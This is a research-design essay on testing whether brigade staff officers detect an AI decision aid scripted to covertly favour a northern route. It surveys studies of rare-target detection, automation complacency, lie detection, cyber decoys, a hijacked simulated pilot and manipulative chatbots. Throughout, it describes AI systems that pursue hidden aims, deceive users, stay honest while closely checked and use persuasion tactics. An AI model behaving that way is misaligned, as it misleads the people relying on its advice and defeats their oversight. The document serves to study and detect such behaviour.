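At a base rate of 1%, a commander who withdrew every accused aid would remove 99 that weren't skewed for every eight that were. For accusations to be right half the time, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.8%. An accusation is still useful, because it raises the chance that the aid is skewed from 1% to 7%. That could justify a closer check, such as entering the travel times by hand, but it would hardly justify withdrawing the aid.

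The false alarm rate also depends on what the other aids are like. In the earlier invented four-arm example, the share of staffs that accused their aid ranged from 2% with the honest aid to 45% with the skewed one. With arms of equal size, 52% of those accusations would be correct. If the 75% of aids that weren't skewed had all been honest, the figure would be 88%. A study should therefore report false alarms separately for each type of aid, so that readers can recalculate the figure for the mix of aids they expect in service.

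Researchers can run a study at a 50% base rate and use the formula for every other base rate only if *H* and *F* stay the same when skewed aids become rare. Research on rare events suggests that they may change.

### Searching for rare targets

The best-known evidence comes from visual search. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a target, such as a tool, in cluttered images. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect also appears outside the laboratory. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of Airport Scanner, a baggage-screening game, spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the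 time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the effect and clarified its cause by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity (*d′*), but it had a very large effect on people's criterion, the amount of evidence they want before reporting a target (a standardised difference of 1.80). Professionals shifted their criterion about as much as novices, so experience may offer officers little protection. The size of the shift is less certain, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

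A stricter criterion reduces false alarms as well as hits. If staffs with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate became stricter without getting worse at telling skewed aids from sound ones, they might have 60% hits and 3% false alarms. At a base rate of 10%, 69% of their accusations would then be correct instead of 47%, but they would miss twice as many skewed aids. The predictive values in the table could therefore be too low for officers who know that skewed aids are rare.

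The shift was larger when researchers told people after each trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as members of the rare category. Researchers have also made searchers less strict by giving them false feedback, so the shift seems to depend on what people believe about the rate as well as on the rate itself. Officers in a headquarters may never learn whether an aid was skewed, and Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in such settings. They also list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the things that can alter the effect.

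These search tasks resemble checking an aid's recommendations one at a time, so their results apply more to the touch rate than to the base rate. Targets appeared 2 to 5% of the time in most of the experiments and more than 10% of the time in only a few, so the results are weak evidence about a touch rate of 20%. Officers could also miss a hidden aim even if they caught several of the individual errors, because the aim is a pattern across many recommendations.

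Lapses of attention may be part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after comparing 60 people searching for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. Remedies have had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, only one of which improved detection. That attempt inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports more success with scattered practice trials containing known targets, but the benefit depended on how often the practice target matched the real one. Practising on an aid that favours a fuel supplier might therefore do little to help officers notice one that favours a route.

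### Monitoring automation that seems to work

People who supervise automation can also stop checking it. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions and missed some of them. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures.

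This finding comes from comparing constant with changing reliability, and the constant group included people whose system was often wrong. It therefore suggests that steady performance makes people check less, although experimenters sometimes cite it as evidence that people miss failures because they are rare. Steady performance is a problem for the brigade because its skewed aid stays right about 80% of the time throughout the campaign.

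Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the system was. A study in which brigade staffs only judge the aid's routes could therefore make them look far more vigilant than they would be in service. The staffs should also have to write orders, answer calls and deal with breakdowns.

### Assuming that others are honest

The central idea of truth-default theory, which communication researcher Timothy Levine explains in IAI's *When to believe lies*, is that people who aren't looking for deception may never consider it. People tend to believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and this usually works because most communication is honest.

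One consequence is that people are better at recognising truths than lies, so their overall score depends on how many of each they hear. The Park–Levine model expresses this as

overall accuracy = share of truths × accuracy on truths + share of lies × accuracy on lies

Levine puts average accuracy in lie-detection experiments at just under 54%. Someone who correctly judged 70% of truths and 38% of lies would score 54% on an even mixture. If 90% of the messages were true, the same person would score 67% while missing 62% of the lies. Levine, Clare and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends on the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people (*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*). In all three, accuracy rose linearly with that share (average *r* = 0.61), whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched.

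Overall accuracy cannot be used as a measure for the brigade, because a staff that never suspected any aid would still judge 75% of them correctly if 25% were skewed, and 90% if 10% were.

The model assumes that a person's accuracy on lies stays fixed as the base rate changes, but visual search studies find that people miss more targets as targets become rarer. This difference may be because searchers learn the rate over hundreds of trials, while someone judging a few messages may never notice it. A staff with one aid and no feedback is more like the person judging messages.

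Researchers disagree about why people are so trusting. Street describes people as adaptive lie detectors who lean towards belief as a sensible response to uncertainty, rather than by default. If that is right, telling officers how common skewed aids are should change their judgments considerably. If trust is a passive default, mentioning that an aid could be skewed may matter more than saying how common skewed aids are. In experiments, warnings have reduced this trust without eliminating it. However, those experiments concerned messages from other people, and officers may not think of a travel-time estimate as something that could be honest or dishonest.

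### The Tularosa study

The closest model for testing a warning is the Tularosa study in cybersecurity. It tested whether decoys (fake computers) hinder people who break into a network, and whether it matters if the intruders know that deception is possible. The participants were professional red teamers, who attack networks to test them. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports that 139 took part and analyses the results of 123.

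Each participant worked alone for a day on an identical simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost like real machines but could not be broken into. Separately, the researchers told about half of the participants that there might be deception on the network. Combining the two conditions produced four groups (a 2 × 2 design).

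| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful break-ins reported (average) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected attacks on real machines using EternalBlue, a well-known exploit (average) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants seen copying valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

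Participants who faced the decoys reported significantly fewer successful break-ins. Fewer of them copied valuable files, although that difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.055). More than half of the commands they aimed at specific machines went to decoys.

A warning made the decoys more effective, contrary to the common view that deception has to stay secret. Warned participants aimed their main attack tool at an average of 3.4 decoys, compared with 1.7 for unwarned participants, and they first touched a decoy after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants were hunting for the deception, and one participant admitted wasting a lot of time on this. Eleven warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. The researchers interpret this as slower progress, but greater caution at the last step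 would have produced the same result.

When there were no decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect. Reported break-ins averaged 4.8 and 8.4 in the two groups, but individual results varied widely, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups of 28 and 35. Some warned participants blamed deception that didn't exist. One wrote that the network "was filled with deception" and described spending most of the day on false leads. The researchers suspect that their simulated network was too tidy to give people much to misinterpret. In an earlier pilot on a working network, warned attackers had become convinced that real machines were fake.

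Warnings also raised suspicion less than decoys did. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense*, Ferguson-Walter (2020) reports how strongly participants believed deception was present, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.60 with decoys and 2.19 without, a clear difference. It was 3.21 with a warning and 2.58 without, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.125).

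Suspicion rarely helped participants identify the decoys. Only one expert correctly identified any, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot" (a trap for attackers). The brigade study could have the same problem if a warned officer suspects the aid but can't say what goal it is skewed toward.

The results warrant some caution. The researchers tested many outcomes and left out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so a few of the results close to the 5% threshold may be due to chance. Participants also had only one day for work that often takes them a week or more.

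### Carrying the design over to officers

In the brigade version, the skewed aid replaces the decoys. Half the staffs get an honest aid and half get a skewed one, and half of each group hear a warning. Staffs with a skewed aid and no warning show how often officers become suspicious unprompted. Those with an honest aid and a warning show how many false accusations the warning causes.

In an invented example, staffs without a warning accuse 20% of skewed aids and 2% of honest ones, while warned staffs accuse 45% and 9%. The warning more than doubles detection, but sensitivity (*d′*) is about 1.21 in both cases. Warned staffs are more willing to accuse an aid but no better at telling skewed aids from honest ones. In a study with only skewed aids, the warning would have looked like a clear success.

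The biased aid makes this a harder and more useful test. Officers can clear an honest aid of suspicion by checking it and finding no errors, but the biased aid's errors all favour the north, so a warned staff might easily suspect a hidden aim. If researchers can run only four groups, they should cross the warning with the biased and skewed aids. They can add the honest aid to test whether a warning also makes staffs reject good advice.

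Several details of Tularosa need changing. Its design paper, *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues), explains that the daily report asked warned participants explicitly about the nature of any deception. That question may have prompted some of their answers, so every brigade staff should get the same questions in the same order. The material also needs some ordinary delays and errors, such as late patrol reports and a misspelt village name, because a warned staff with nothing odd to explain has little reason to raise a false alarm.

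On a second day, Tularosa also removed the decoys and warnings from every group that had them, but Ferguson-Walter found that some participants kept looking for deception. Officers can't forget a warning either, so researchers should compare warned staffs with other staffs rather than compare the same staffs before and after the warning. They should also warn a whole staff at once, since officers who heard the warning would probably pass it on to the rest.

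### Comparing the options

This table compares three base rates and three things to tell officers.

| Option | Realism | Statistical cost | Honesty toward participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of 50% | Probably far too high, but a staff with one aid can't see it | Lowest, with 20 skewed aids among 40 staffs | No problem unless researchers imply a lower rate |
| Base rate of 10% | Closer to a rare threat, though nobody knows the true rate | High, with only four skewed aids among 40 staffs | The same |
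| One skewed aid in a long series | Highest, because officers get used to honest aids first | Few staffs but many sessions | Researchers keep officers in the dark for longest |
| No warning | High for staffs that trust the software they receive | May produce too few accusations to analyse | Weakest, because it withholds the purpose of the study |
| General warning | Good if headquarters start to give such briefings | Moderate, because officers will imagine different rates | Good, because the warning is true for every staff |
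| Stated probability | Low, because nobody could give officers the true figure | Low, because everyone starts from the same number | Best, provided that the number is true |

A 10% base rate of skewed aids is more realistic than 50%, but it would take about 111 staffs to compare skewed aids with the rest as precisely as 40 staffs allow at 50%. If each staff uses one aid and gets no feedback, the money spent on the extra staffs is largely wasted, because officers can't tell whether 10% or 50% of the other staffs have a skewed aid. Their beliefs about the rate will affect their behaviour, but they form those beliefs from the briefing, their experience of other software and gossip. The researchers should therefore ask officers not to discuss the aids with other staffs until the study is over.

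Of these options, only a long series lets officers experience the base rate for themselves, but each aid has to stay in use long enough for its aim to show. If the brigade changed aids every session, each one would make only eight recommendations, and an ideal observer needs about 29. Giving each aid four sessions would provide 32, but a series of ten aids would then take 40 sessions. The researchers would also have to vary the skewed aid's position in the series and avoid telling staffs afterwards which aids had been honest, since that feedback could make them stricter than officers in service.

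A briefing can truthfully warn every staff, including those with an unskewed aid, that some aids in the study may work towards an outcome of their own, because the aids are assigned at random. Any stated probability has to match the real base rate. Telling officers that one aid in ten is skewed when the true figure is one in four would be a lie, and officers who found out might distrust later studies too. Leaving out the warning is a milder form of deception, but it still needs ethical approval and a full debriefing.

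### Which combination to use

To test whether officers notice a hidden aim unprompted, the researchers should use the four equal arms, which give a base rate of 25%, and not mention hidden aims. They can still tell every staff that the aid is useful but not perfectly reliable, much as Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues told participants in their artillery task. This warning prepares officers for errors without suggesting a motive, and it is the best choice for the main brigade study.

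The 2 × 2 design, with biased and skewed aids in equal numbers, is needed to test whether a warning helps. The warning should be general, because that is the kind a headquarters could give. The warnings that Smith and colleagues tested worked well, but they named the chat assistant's tactics and incentives. A brigade is unlikely to know those details, so a general warning may achieve much less.

To test whether officers can detect a skewed aid at all, researchers should skew half of the aids and tell officers they have done so. Given this much help, a low detection rate would be strong evidence that unprompted staffs would also fail, but a high rate would be only weak evidence that they would succeed, since they would have no reason to look.

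The effect of rarity itself is harder to study. In one practical design, researchers would divide staffs into two pools, give skewed aids to 10% of one and 50% of the other, and tell each pool its true rate. With 40 staffs in the first pool, only four would have a skewed aid, so the study could compare how often staffs wrongly accuse a sound aid, but would give poor evidence on how often they miss a skewed one. A long series of trials would give better evidence on misses if a unit could spare the time.

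Researchers can estimate how likely an accusation in the field is to be correct by putting the hit and false alarm rates from the unprompted study into the formula, along with several possible base rates. The unprompted study suits this estimate because its officers' expectations are likely to be closest to those of officers in the field. If skewed aids became a familiar problem, the results from warned staffs would be a better guide.

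## Running the study over many sessions

Officers' expectations of an aid also depend on how long they have worked with it. In a single session of eight choices, the brigade's skewed aid would distort only one or two recommendations. An officer who caught two errors would have little reason to think they were connected.

A single session also leaves out much of what happens in a real headquarters. Officers may check the aid's advice less after weeks of good advice. An officer who doubts a bridge limit may hand over a month later to a successor who is given the figure but not told about the doubt. A misaligned aid may give honest advice at first, perhaps because its aim doesn't conflict with the early tasks, or because it behaves well while people are still checking it closely.

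### A hijacking in the tenth mission

One experiment with repeated sessions did include a machine that began working against its users. For *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019), McNeese, Demir and colleagues recruited 22 pairs of students to photograph targets from a simulated aircraft. One student planned the route and the other took the photographs. The researchers told them that a synthetic agent was flying the aircraft, but the pilot was an experimenter in another room, typing with a restricted vocabulary. Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, four on the first day and six on a second day one or two weeks later.

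The teams had to overcome three kinds of problems. In automation failures, a display lost information that the team needed, such as the aircraft's speed. In autonomy failures, the pilot misunderstood a message or flew on before the photographer had finished. In the cyber-attack, the hijacked pilot headed for enemy territory while denying that it was going there. According to Lematta (2019), *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, teams faced one automation failure and one autonomy failure in every mission after the first, but the hijacking happened only once, late in the tenth.

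About 65% of teams overcame the automation failures, and 64% overcame the autonomy failures. Only nine of the 22 teams (41%) overcame the hijacking, which they did by noticing where the aircraft was going and reporting it in time.

These figures don't show that people handle malicious attacks worse than malfunctions. Nine successes in 22 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 61% (a 95% confidence interval). Each team faced the hijacking only once, but faced each other kind of failure nine times and had practised on eight of those before the hijacking. The hijacking also came at the end of a long day, and *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) reports that the last mission had a heavier workload than the others. Any of these differences could explain the lower figure. *An Empirical Exploration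 of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues) left the hijacking out of its analysis because it happened only once.

The teams also did not have to infer an aim, because during training the experimenters had shown each navigator the enemy waypoint and explained whom to alert if the aircraft headed there. More than half of the teams still failed to stop the aircraft. They had an innocent explanation for odd behaviour, because the researchers had told them that the pilot had limited communication capacity (Grimm, Demir and colleagues, 2018, *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming*).

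The recurring failures are more useful for studying change over time. Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that as the missions went on, teams overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures. One explanation Demir and colleagues offer for the trouble with autonomy failures is that participants trusted the agent too much and themselves too little. They also point out that a failed display is easier to recognise than an agent behaving strangely.

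On a five-point scale, average trust in the agent fell from 4.09 after the fourth mission to 3.54 after the tenth, which complicates the first explanation. The later questionnaire followed the hijacking, so the ratings can't show whether trust declined gradually or dropped in the last few minutes. The brigade's researchers should therefore measure trust after every session.

Lematta also counted messages outside the usual routine that were new in content, sender or recipient. The average per team fell from about 43 in the first mission to 26 in the eighth, then rose to 45 in the tenth. Teams apparently tried fewer new exchanges once the work became familiar. A similar decline could make a brigade's staff sections less likely to compare their estimates.

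### How earlier advice affects later trust

Jones and colleagues followed people through five conversations with a language model in one sitting. In one experiment, the model argued for either the right answer in all of the first four conversations or the wrong answer in all four. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant had been confident about. Five conversations is a short history, but the design isolates the effect of feedback because some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others never did.

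The table gives the share of these 203 students who abandoned their correct answer in the fifth conversation.

| | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row from the model did not measurably protect people from the next one (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Yet these participants had resisted some of the earlier falsehoods. When the model disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. They doubted particular claims without becoming more sceptical of the model. A brigade staff might likewise reject a bad recommendation in session 4 and trust the aid just as much in session 5.

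The participants whose model had been right four times were in much the same position as a staff whose aid is not skewed at first. Two-thirds of those who had seen feedback then switched from a correct answer to a false one, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. So feedback protected people from a model that was wrong from the start, but made them easier to mislead if the model had first been right.

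Feedback may also give less protection on close decisions like the brigade's. In two earlier experiments, participants had been unsure about the fifth question. A model that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of them in the experiment with feedback and 89% in the one without.

A long honest period may not raise trust much, because people trusted the model from the beginning. In the first conversation of the last experiment, where everyone received feedback, the model persuaded 83% of participants who disagreed with it. After four correct answers it persuaded 90%, a rise that could be due to chance. The increase was clearer, from 74% to 90%, in an exploratory comparison that allowed for how often the model was right. These results come from quiz questions with no reward for accuracy, and Jones and colleagues warn that hundreds of interactions over months could have quite different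 effects.

### A schedule for the brigade

In the brigade study as described so far, the faulty, biased and skewed aids make errors from session 1. Officers using them have no initial period without these errors, so the effect of the skew is hard to separate from the effect of time. If staffs became wary in session 6, the cause could be the accumulated errors, boredom or a news story about AI that week.

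Varying when the imperfect aid's script starts solves both problems. The researchers hold one session a week for 12 weeks and randomly assign each staff with an imperfect aid to start that script in session 3, 5 or 7. Until then, the staff sees the honest aid's script, which staffs in the honest arm see throughout.

| Start of the skew | Honest sessions beforehand | Informative decisions remaining | Distorted recommendations expected |
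|---|---|---|---|
| Session 3 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| Session 5 | 4 | 64 | About 13 |
| Session 7 | 6 | 48 | About 10 |
| Never | 12 | None | 0 |

If staffs grow wary about three sessions after their aid changes, no matter which session the change comes in, the change is the likely cause. But if every staff grows wary in session 6, including those with the unskewed aid, the researchers should look for another explanation.

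Starting the skew later gives officers less evidence. The 48 decisions left after session 7 are enough for an ideal observer checking one possible aim, but not for one checking 20, so a staff that finds nothing may not be at fault. However, the later start also gives the staff a better comparison. The aid recommends the north about 24 times in the first six sessions and 34 times in the last six, a change that an officer who keeps good notes could spot.

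The faulty and biased aids follow the same timetable. The biased aid's defect could come from a map update that drops the new southern road. In that case, all the aids, including the honest one, should announce a routine update in sessions 3, 5 and 7, so that the announcement doesn't identify the imperfect ones.

The patrol's report on southern travel times has to move from session 7 to session 9. Otherwise, staffs in the latest group would correct the biased aid's defect in the same session it first appeared. Moving the report gives that group 16 decisions before the correction and leaves everyone 32 afterwards, just above the average of 29 that an ideal observer needs to distinguish the biased aid from the skewed one.

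With ten staffs in the skewed arm, only three or four would begin at each point. That is too few to show whether a longer honest period makes officers easier to mislead, which would take a larger study. The staggered starts mainly help separate the effect of the skew from that of time.

### How much to tell staffs about results

The aircraft teams saw their scores after each mission, next to the high scores. A brigade staff would normally learn how it had done only when its own convoy arrived.

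That information is nearly useless for catching a single distortion. The skewed aid's errors add an average of six minutes to a journey of about six hours. If weather, breakdowns and traffic give arrival times a standard deviation of about 20 minutes, officers would need about 90 trips on each route before a six-minute difference in the averages reached two standard errors. The whole campaign has only 96 trips.

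At the other extreme, the researchers could reveal the actual times for both routes after every session. Officers would see that the aid had slowed them once or twice that week, and would soon notice that all the errors that slowed them favoured the north. This would test whether they can recognise a pattern after being shown the errors, which is a much easier task than they would have in service.

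For the main study, it is best to report only the arrival of each convoy the staff sent. A follow-up could randomly give half the staffs the times for both routes. Jones and colleagues compared immediate, authoritative feedback with none at all, and they point out that feedback outside the laboratory may be late, vague or hard to attribute to the adviser. The follow-up could therefore include a third group that gets the times for both routes two sessions late.

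Results also have to carry over between sessions so that harm can accumulate as it would in a real operation. A running total of supplies delivered does this while keeping the 96 choices the same for every staff. Late convoys lower the total, and the commander has to explain the shortfall. If late convoys changed the next session's choices instead, staffs would soon face different problems, and some would have more informative decisions than others.

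### Umpires, rumours and other leaks

Umpires simulate the world outside the headquarters by answering radio calls, reporting what patrols find and announcing arrivals. Nobody tells them which aid a staff has, but they could work it out over 12 weeks and start to hint at it. The researchers should keep the aid's screens out of the umpires' sight and rotate the umpires so that each works with staffs in all four arms. At the end, each umpire guesses which aid every staff had. If the guesses are right much more often than the 25% expected by chance, the umpires may have given the staffs hints.

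Running more sessions won't remove an umpire's bias. An umpire who always makes northern delays sound serious will have the same influence in session 12 as in session 1. League and Dawson (2026) argue similarly in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that running a biased AI player through a wargame a thousand times measures its behaviour precisely but doesn't correct the bias.

Officers will also ask umpires awkward questions, such as whether the bridge limit on the screen is right. Umpires should speak only as people in the scenario and never comment on the aid. If an officer asks the engineers to measure the bridge, the umpire waits a standard 15 minutes, then gives the answer from a table that is the same in every arm. If the table has no answer, a controller who doesn't know the arm makes a ruling and adds it to the table so other staffs get the same reply.

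A recent wargame led to nearly the opposite advice. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) describes a game in which 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played five turns of an Arctic crisis against a language model acting as Russia. Wolfe recommends giving such an AI a defined objective and letting the gamemaster see that objective throughout, to check that the AI's actions serve a purpose. This makes sense when everybody knows the AI is the adversary. In the brigade study, a red-team member who never meets the staffs can check this by reading the logs between sessions.

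The Arctic game also gave some evidence of what experienced officers notice over several turns. Participants observed that the AI seemed to keep up the pressure whatever NATO did, but they had trouble interpreting its intent. The AI had no defined long-term objective, so there may have been little intent to interpret. The brigade's skewed aid keeps the same aim from its start session to the end, which gives officers a fairer chance of working out what that aim is.

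Staffs can also give one another clues. With staggered starts, officers whose aid changes in session 3 could warn friends whose aid is not yet skewed. Asking them to keep quiet may not be enough if they share a canteen. The researchers could swap the names of the two routes for half the staffs, so that a rumour about a northern bias would mislead as many people as it helped. They should also ask every officer at the end what they had heard.

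### Practice, absences and handovers

Slides from the Army Test and Evaluation Command on experiments outside the laboratory draw on a 1963 textbook by Campbell and Stanley. The textbook lists alternative explanations for a result, including outside events, practice, repeated testing, changes in how observers score and loss of participants. All of these can build up over 12 weeks. Random starts and the honest arm help with outside events and practice, but the other three need separate rules.

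A practice session lets officers learn the software before session 1, when the researchers start measuring their decisions. Officers will keep improving afterwards, as the aircraft teams did, so the researchers should compare each staff with others in the same week as well as with its own earlier results. Repeated questions about the aid could make officers suspicious, which is another reason to ask every staff the same questions. The scorers should mark answers from all 12 weeks in mixed order after the study ends, because their standards might drift if they marked week by week.

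Absences are almost certain. If each officer has a 5% chance of missing any given session, only 54% will attend all 12. For a staff of five, the chance that nobody misses a session is less than 5%, so about two of the 40 staffs would stay complete. The researchers need reserves who have done the practice session but know nothing about the staff's earlier discussions. They should keep a staff that loses members in its assigned arm for the analysis, since officers who distrust their aid may be the most likely to leave.

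A planned handover is more useful than a series of accidental ones. At the start of session 11, every staff's logistics officer leaves and a reserve takes over, after reading the handover notes and talking to the outgoing officer for ten minutes. By then, even the latest group has had four sessions with its imperfect aid and two since the correction. The researchers can check whether the notes record any suspicion of the aid and whether the newcomer acted on it. The newcomer might also notice a skew that the others had come to accept as normal. The handover happens in the same week for every staff, so it doesn't favour any arm. However, the study can't measure the effect of the handover itself, because no group keeps its officers.

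That comparison belongs in a later experiment. Kass, in *A Framework for Understanding Experiments*, presents campaigns of several experiments as a way to increase validity, and the brigade study could begin such a series. Each follow-up should change only one feature, so that researchers can tell what caused any difference in results. In League and Dawson's test games, for example, the AI players avoided war until the researchers gave one side an explicit objective, and then used nuclear weapons. Earlier researchers had found frequent nuclear use, but their games had both different goals for the players and different available moves, so League and Dawson couldn't tell which difference mattered. The brigade study should change feedback first, given how much it affected people's reliance on the model in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

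## Measuring whether officers infer the hidden aim

By the end of session 12, the researchers know which of the 96 recommendations each staff followed, but not what its officers think the aid is doing. A staff that sent every close convoy south may have worked out that the aid favours the north, or its commander may prefer the southern road. The researchers therefore have to find out what the officers concluded without suggesting the conclusion to them.

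### Six outcomes to record

The table gives six things an officer with the skewed aid might do, each with an example of what that officer might write or say.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Rejects a bad recommendation | "It said north, but the southern road was dry this morning, so we went south." |
| Notices a pattern | "When it picks the slower route, that's nearly always the northern one." |
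| Suspects intent | "I'm starting to wonder whether it's meant to push us somewhere." |
| Names the aim | "It's working to get our supplies onto the northern route, even when that costs us time." |
| Predicts the next distortion | "The south is five minutes faster for tomorrow's fuel convoy. The aid will say north and make the southern threat look worse." |
| Acts on the conclusion | "We've stopped using its rankings, told the commander why and started rechecking the earlier convoys." |

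The outcomes are listed roughly from the weakest evidence that an officer has inferred an aim to the strongest, but officers needn't reach them in that order. An officer with the biased aid can notice the pattern and predict the next error while believing, correctly, that the map is out of date. Another might stop using the aid because they dislike software in general. The researchers should therefore record each outcome separately, and the session in which it first appeared, instead of giving each officer a single score from one to six.

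An officer hasn't inferred the hidden aim if they say the aid favours the north but blame a defect, or if they are sure the aid has a hidden aim but can't say what it is.

### Why low trust is not the same as suspicion

Most studies of decision aids ask people how much they trust the aid. Suppose two officers rate their aid's capability and sincerity from 1 to 7. One thinks it is honest but incompetent, and gives it 2 for capability and 6 for sincerity. The other thinks it is skilfully working against the brigade, and gives it 6 for capability and 2 for sincerity. Both average 4, so an overall trust score can't show whether an officer thinks the aid is unreliable or working against them.

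Suspicion is closer to what the study needs to measure. *The construct of suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) defines it as three things happening at once: uncertainty, extra mental effort (such as looking for other explanations when something doesn't fit) and a perception that somebody may intend harm. The paper treats distrust as a separate state that can lead to suspicion. An officer who thinks the aid's southern travel times are poor distrusts it, and becomes suspicious when starting to ask why the times are always wrong in the same direction and whether somebody intended the error.

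*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes a 20-item questionnaire for measuring how suspicious someone is at a given moment. Researchers have reworded it for particular tasks and used shorter versions with as few as three items. The brigade could use one item for each component of suspicion and report the three answers separately, because a total wouldn't show whether an officer was merely confused or thought the aid might be harmful.

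Even a good suspicion scale doesn't measure whether officers have inferred the hidden aim, because suspicion by definition includes uncertainty. Calhoun and colleagues use that uncertainty to distinguish suspicion from paranoia, in which people are irrationally certain that others mean harm. An officer with good evidence against the aid isn't paranoid, but would also stop feeling unsure. A suspicion score could therefore peak in session 8 and fall in session 10 because the officer had worked out the aim.

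Suspicion could also fall because the officer had given up. In the report's preliminary findings from an experiment with 370 people, suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined. The researcher had predicted a decline, reasoning that suspicion takes too much mental effort to keep up for long. A single questionnaire after session 12 might therefore miss an officer who had serious doubts in session 6 and dropped them.

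Suspicion can also spread through discussion. In another experiment in the report, 31 people watched videos of students, some of whom had cheated, explaining their test scores. Viewers became significantly more suspicious after discussing the videos in a group, particularly if the group included a researcher's accomplice who voiced suspicion. Each officer in the brigade should therefore answer alone before the staff discuss the aid, because five matching answers given after a discussion might reflect one persuasive officer.

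Having officers rate the aid's capability and sincerity separately helps, but the ratings affect each other. When Smith and colleagues asked people to rate their manipulative assistant from 1 to 7, those who had seen warnings about it rated it 1.8 points less ethical than those who hadn't. They also rated it one point less capable, although both groups had used the same assistant. Officers who catch the aid's mistakes might also rate it as less sincere. The brigade's researchers can use such ratings as supporting evidence but need to ask officers directly what they think the aid is doing.

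### Recognising a push and resisting it

Experiments with civilians suggest that people can resist a system's steering without reporting it, and vice versa. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot was scripted to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or lopsided praise for one hotel, in ten of its 28 replies. Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten.

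One group of 30 saw a warning whenever separate software detected a tactic, and could dismiss it with a click. They followed 53.7% of the recommendations that came with a tactic, compared with 71.7% in the group without help. In one choice, 13% of them picked the more expensive, lower-rated of two hotels, which the chatbot had praised, compared with half of the group without help. But the warned participants didn't flag significantly more replies or report greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. A brigade staff could similarly follow fewer northern recommendations without any officer reaching a conclusion about the aid.

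Participants may have noticed more than they flagged, since flagging earned them nothing and the group without help was not told what to look for. The ten tactics also served no common aim, so participants could recognise a manipulative reply but had no overall aim to infer.

The same study suggests that people can notice a tactic and still go along with it. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to have human memories and feelings more often than any other tactic (14% of the time), but still followed 73% of the recommendations that came with those claims. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a shopping experiment in which people who correctly identified that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

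The experiment by Sabour and colleagues supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In its financial scenarios, more people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the manipulative assistant had the list of psychological tactics (11 of 38, compared with 5 of 38 without it), but they switched to harmful options about as often as those whose assistant lacked the list. The extra noticing doesn't seem to have protected anyone. However, the difference in noticing could be due to chance, and the tactics might have made the assistant both more obvious and more persuasive.

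Fewer people mentioned a motive in the emotional scenarios: four of 41 with the tactics and three of 37 without. The researchers counted any comment suggesting an attempt at influence, so these figures may include people who suspected intent but could not name the objective.

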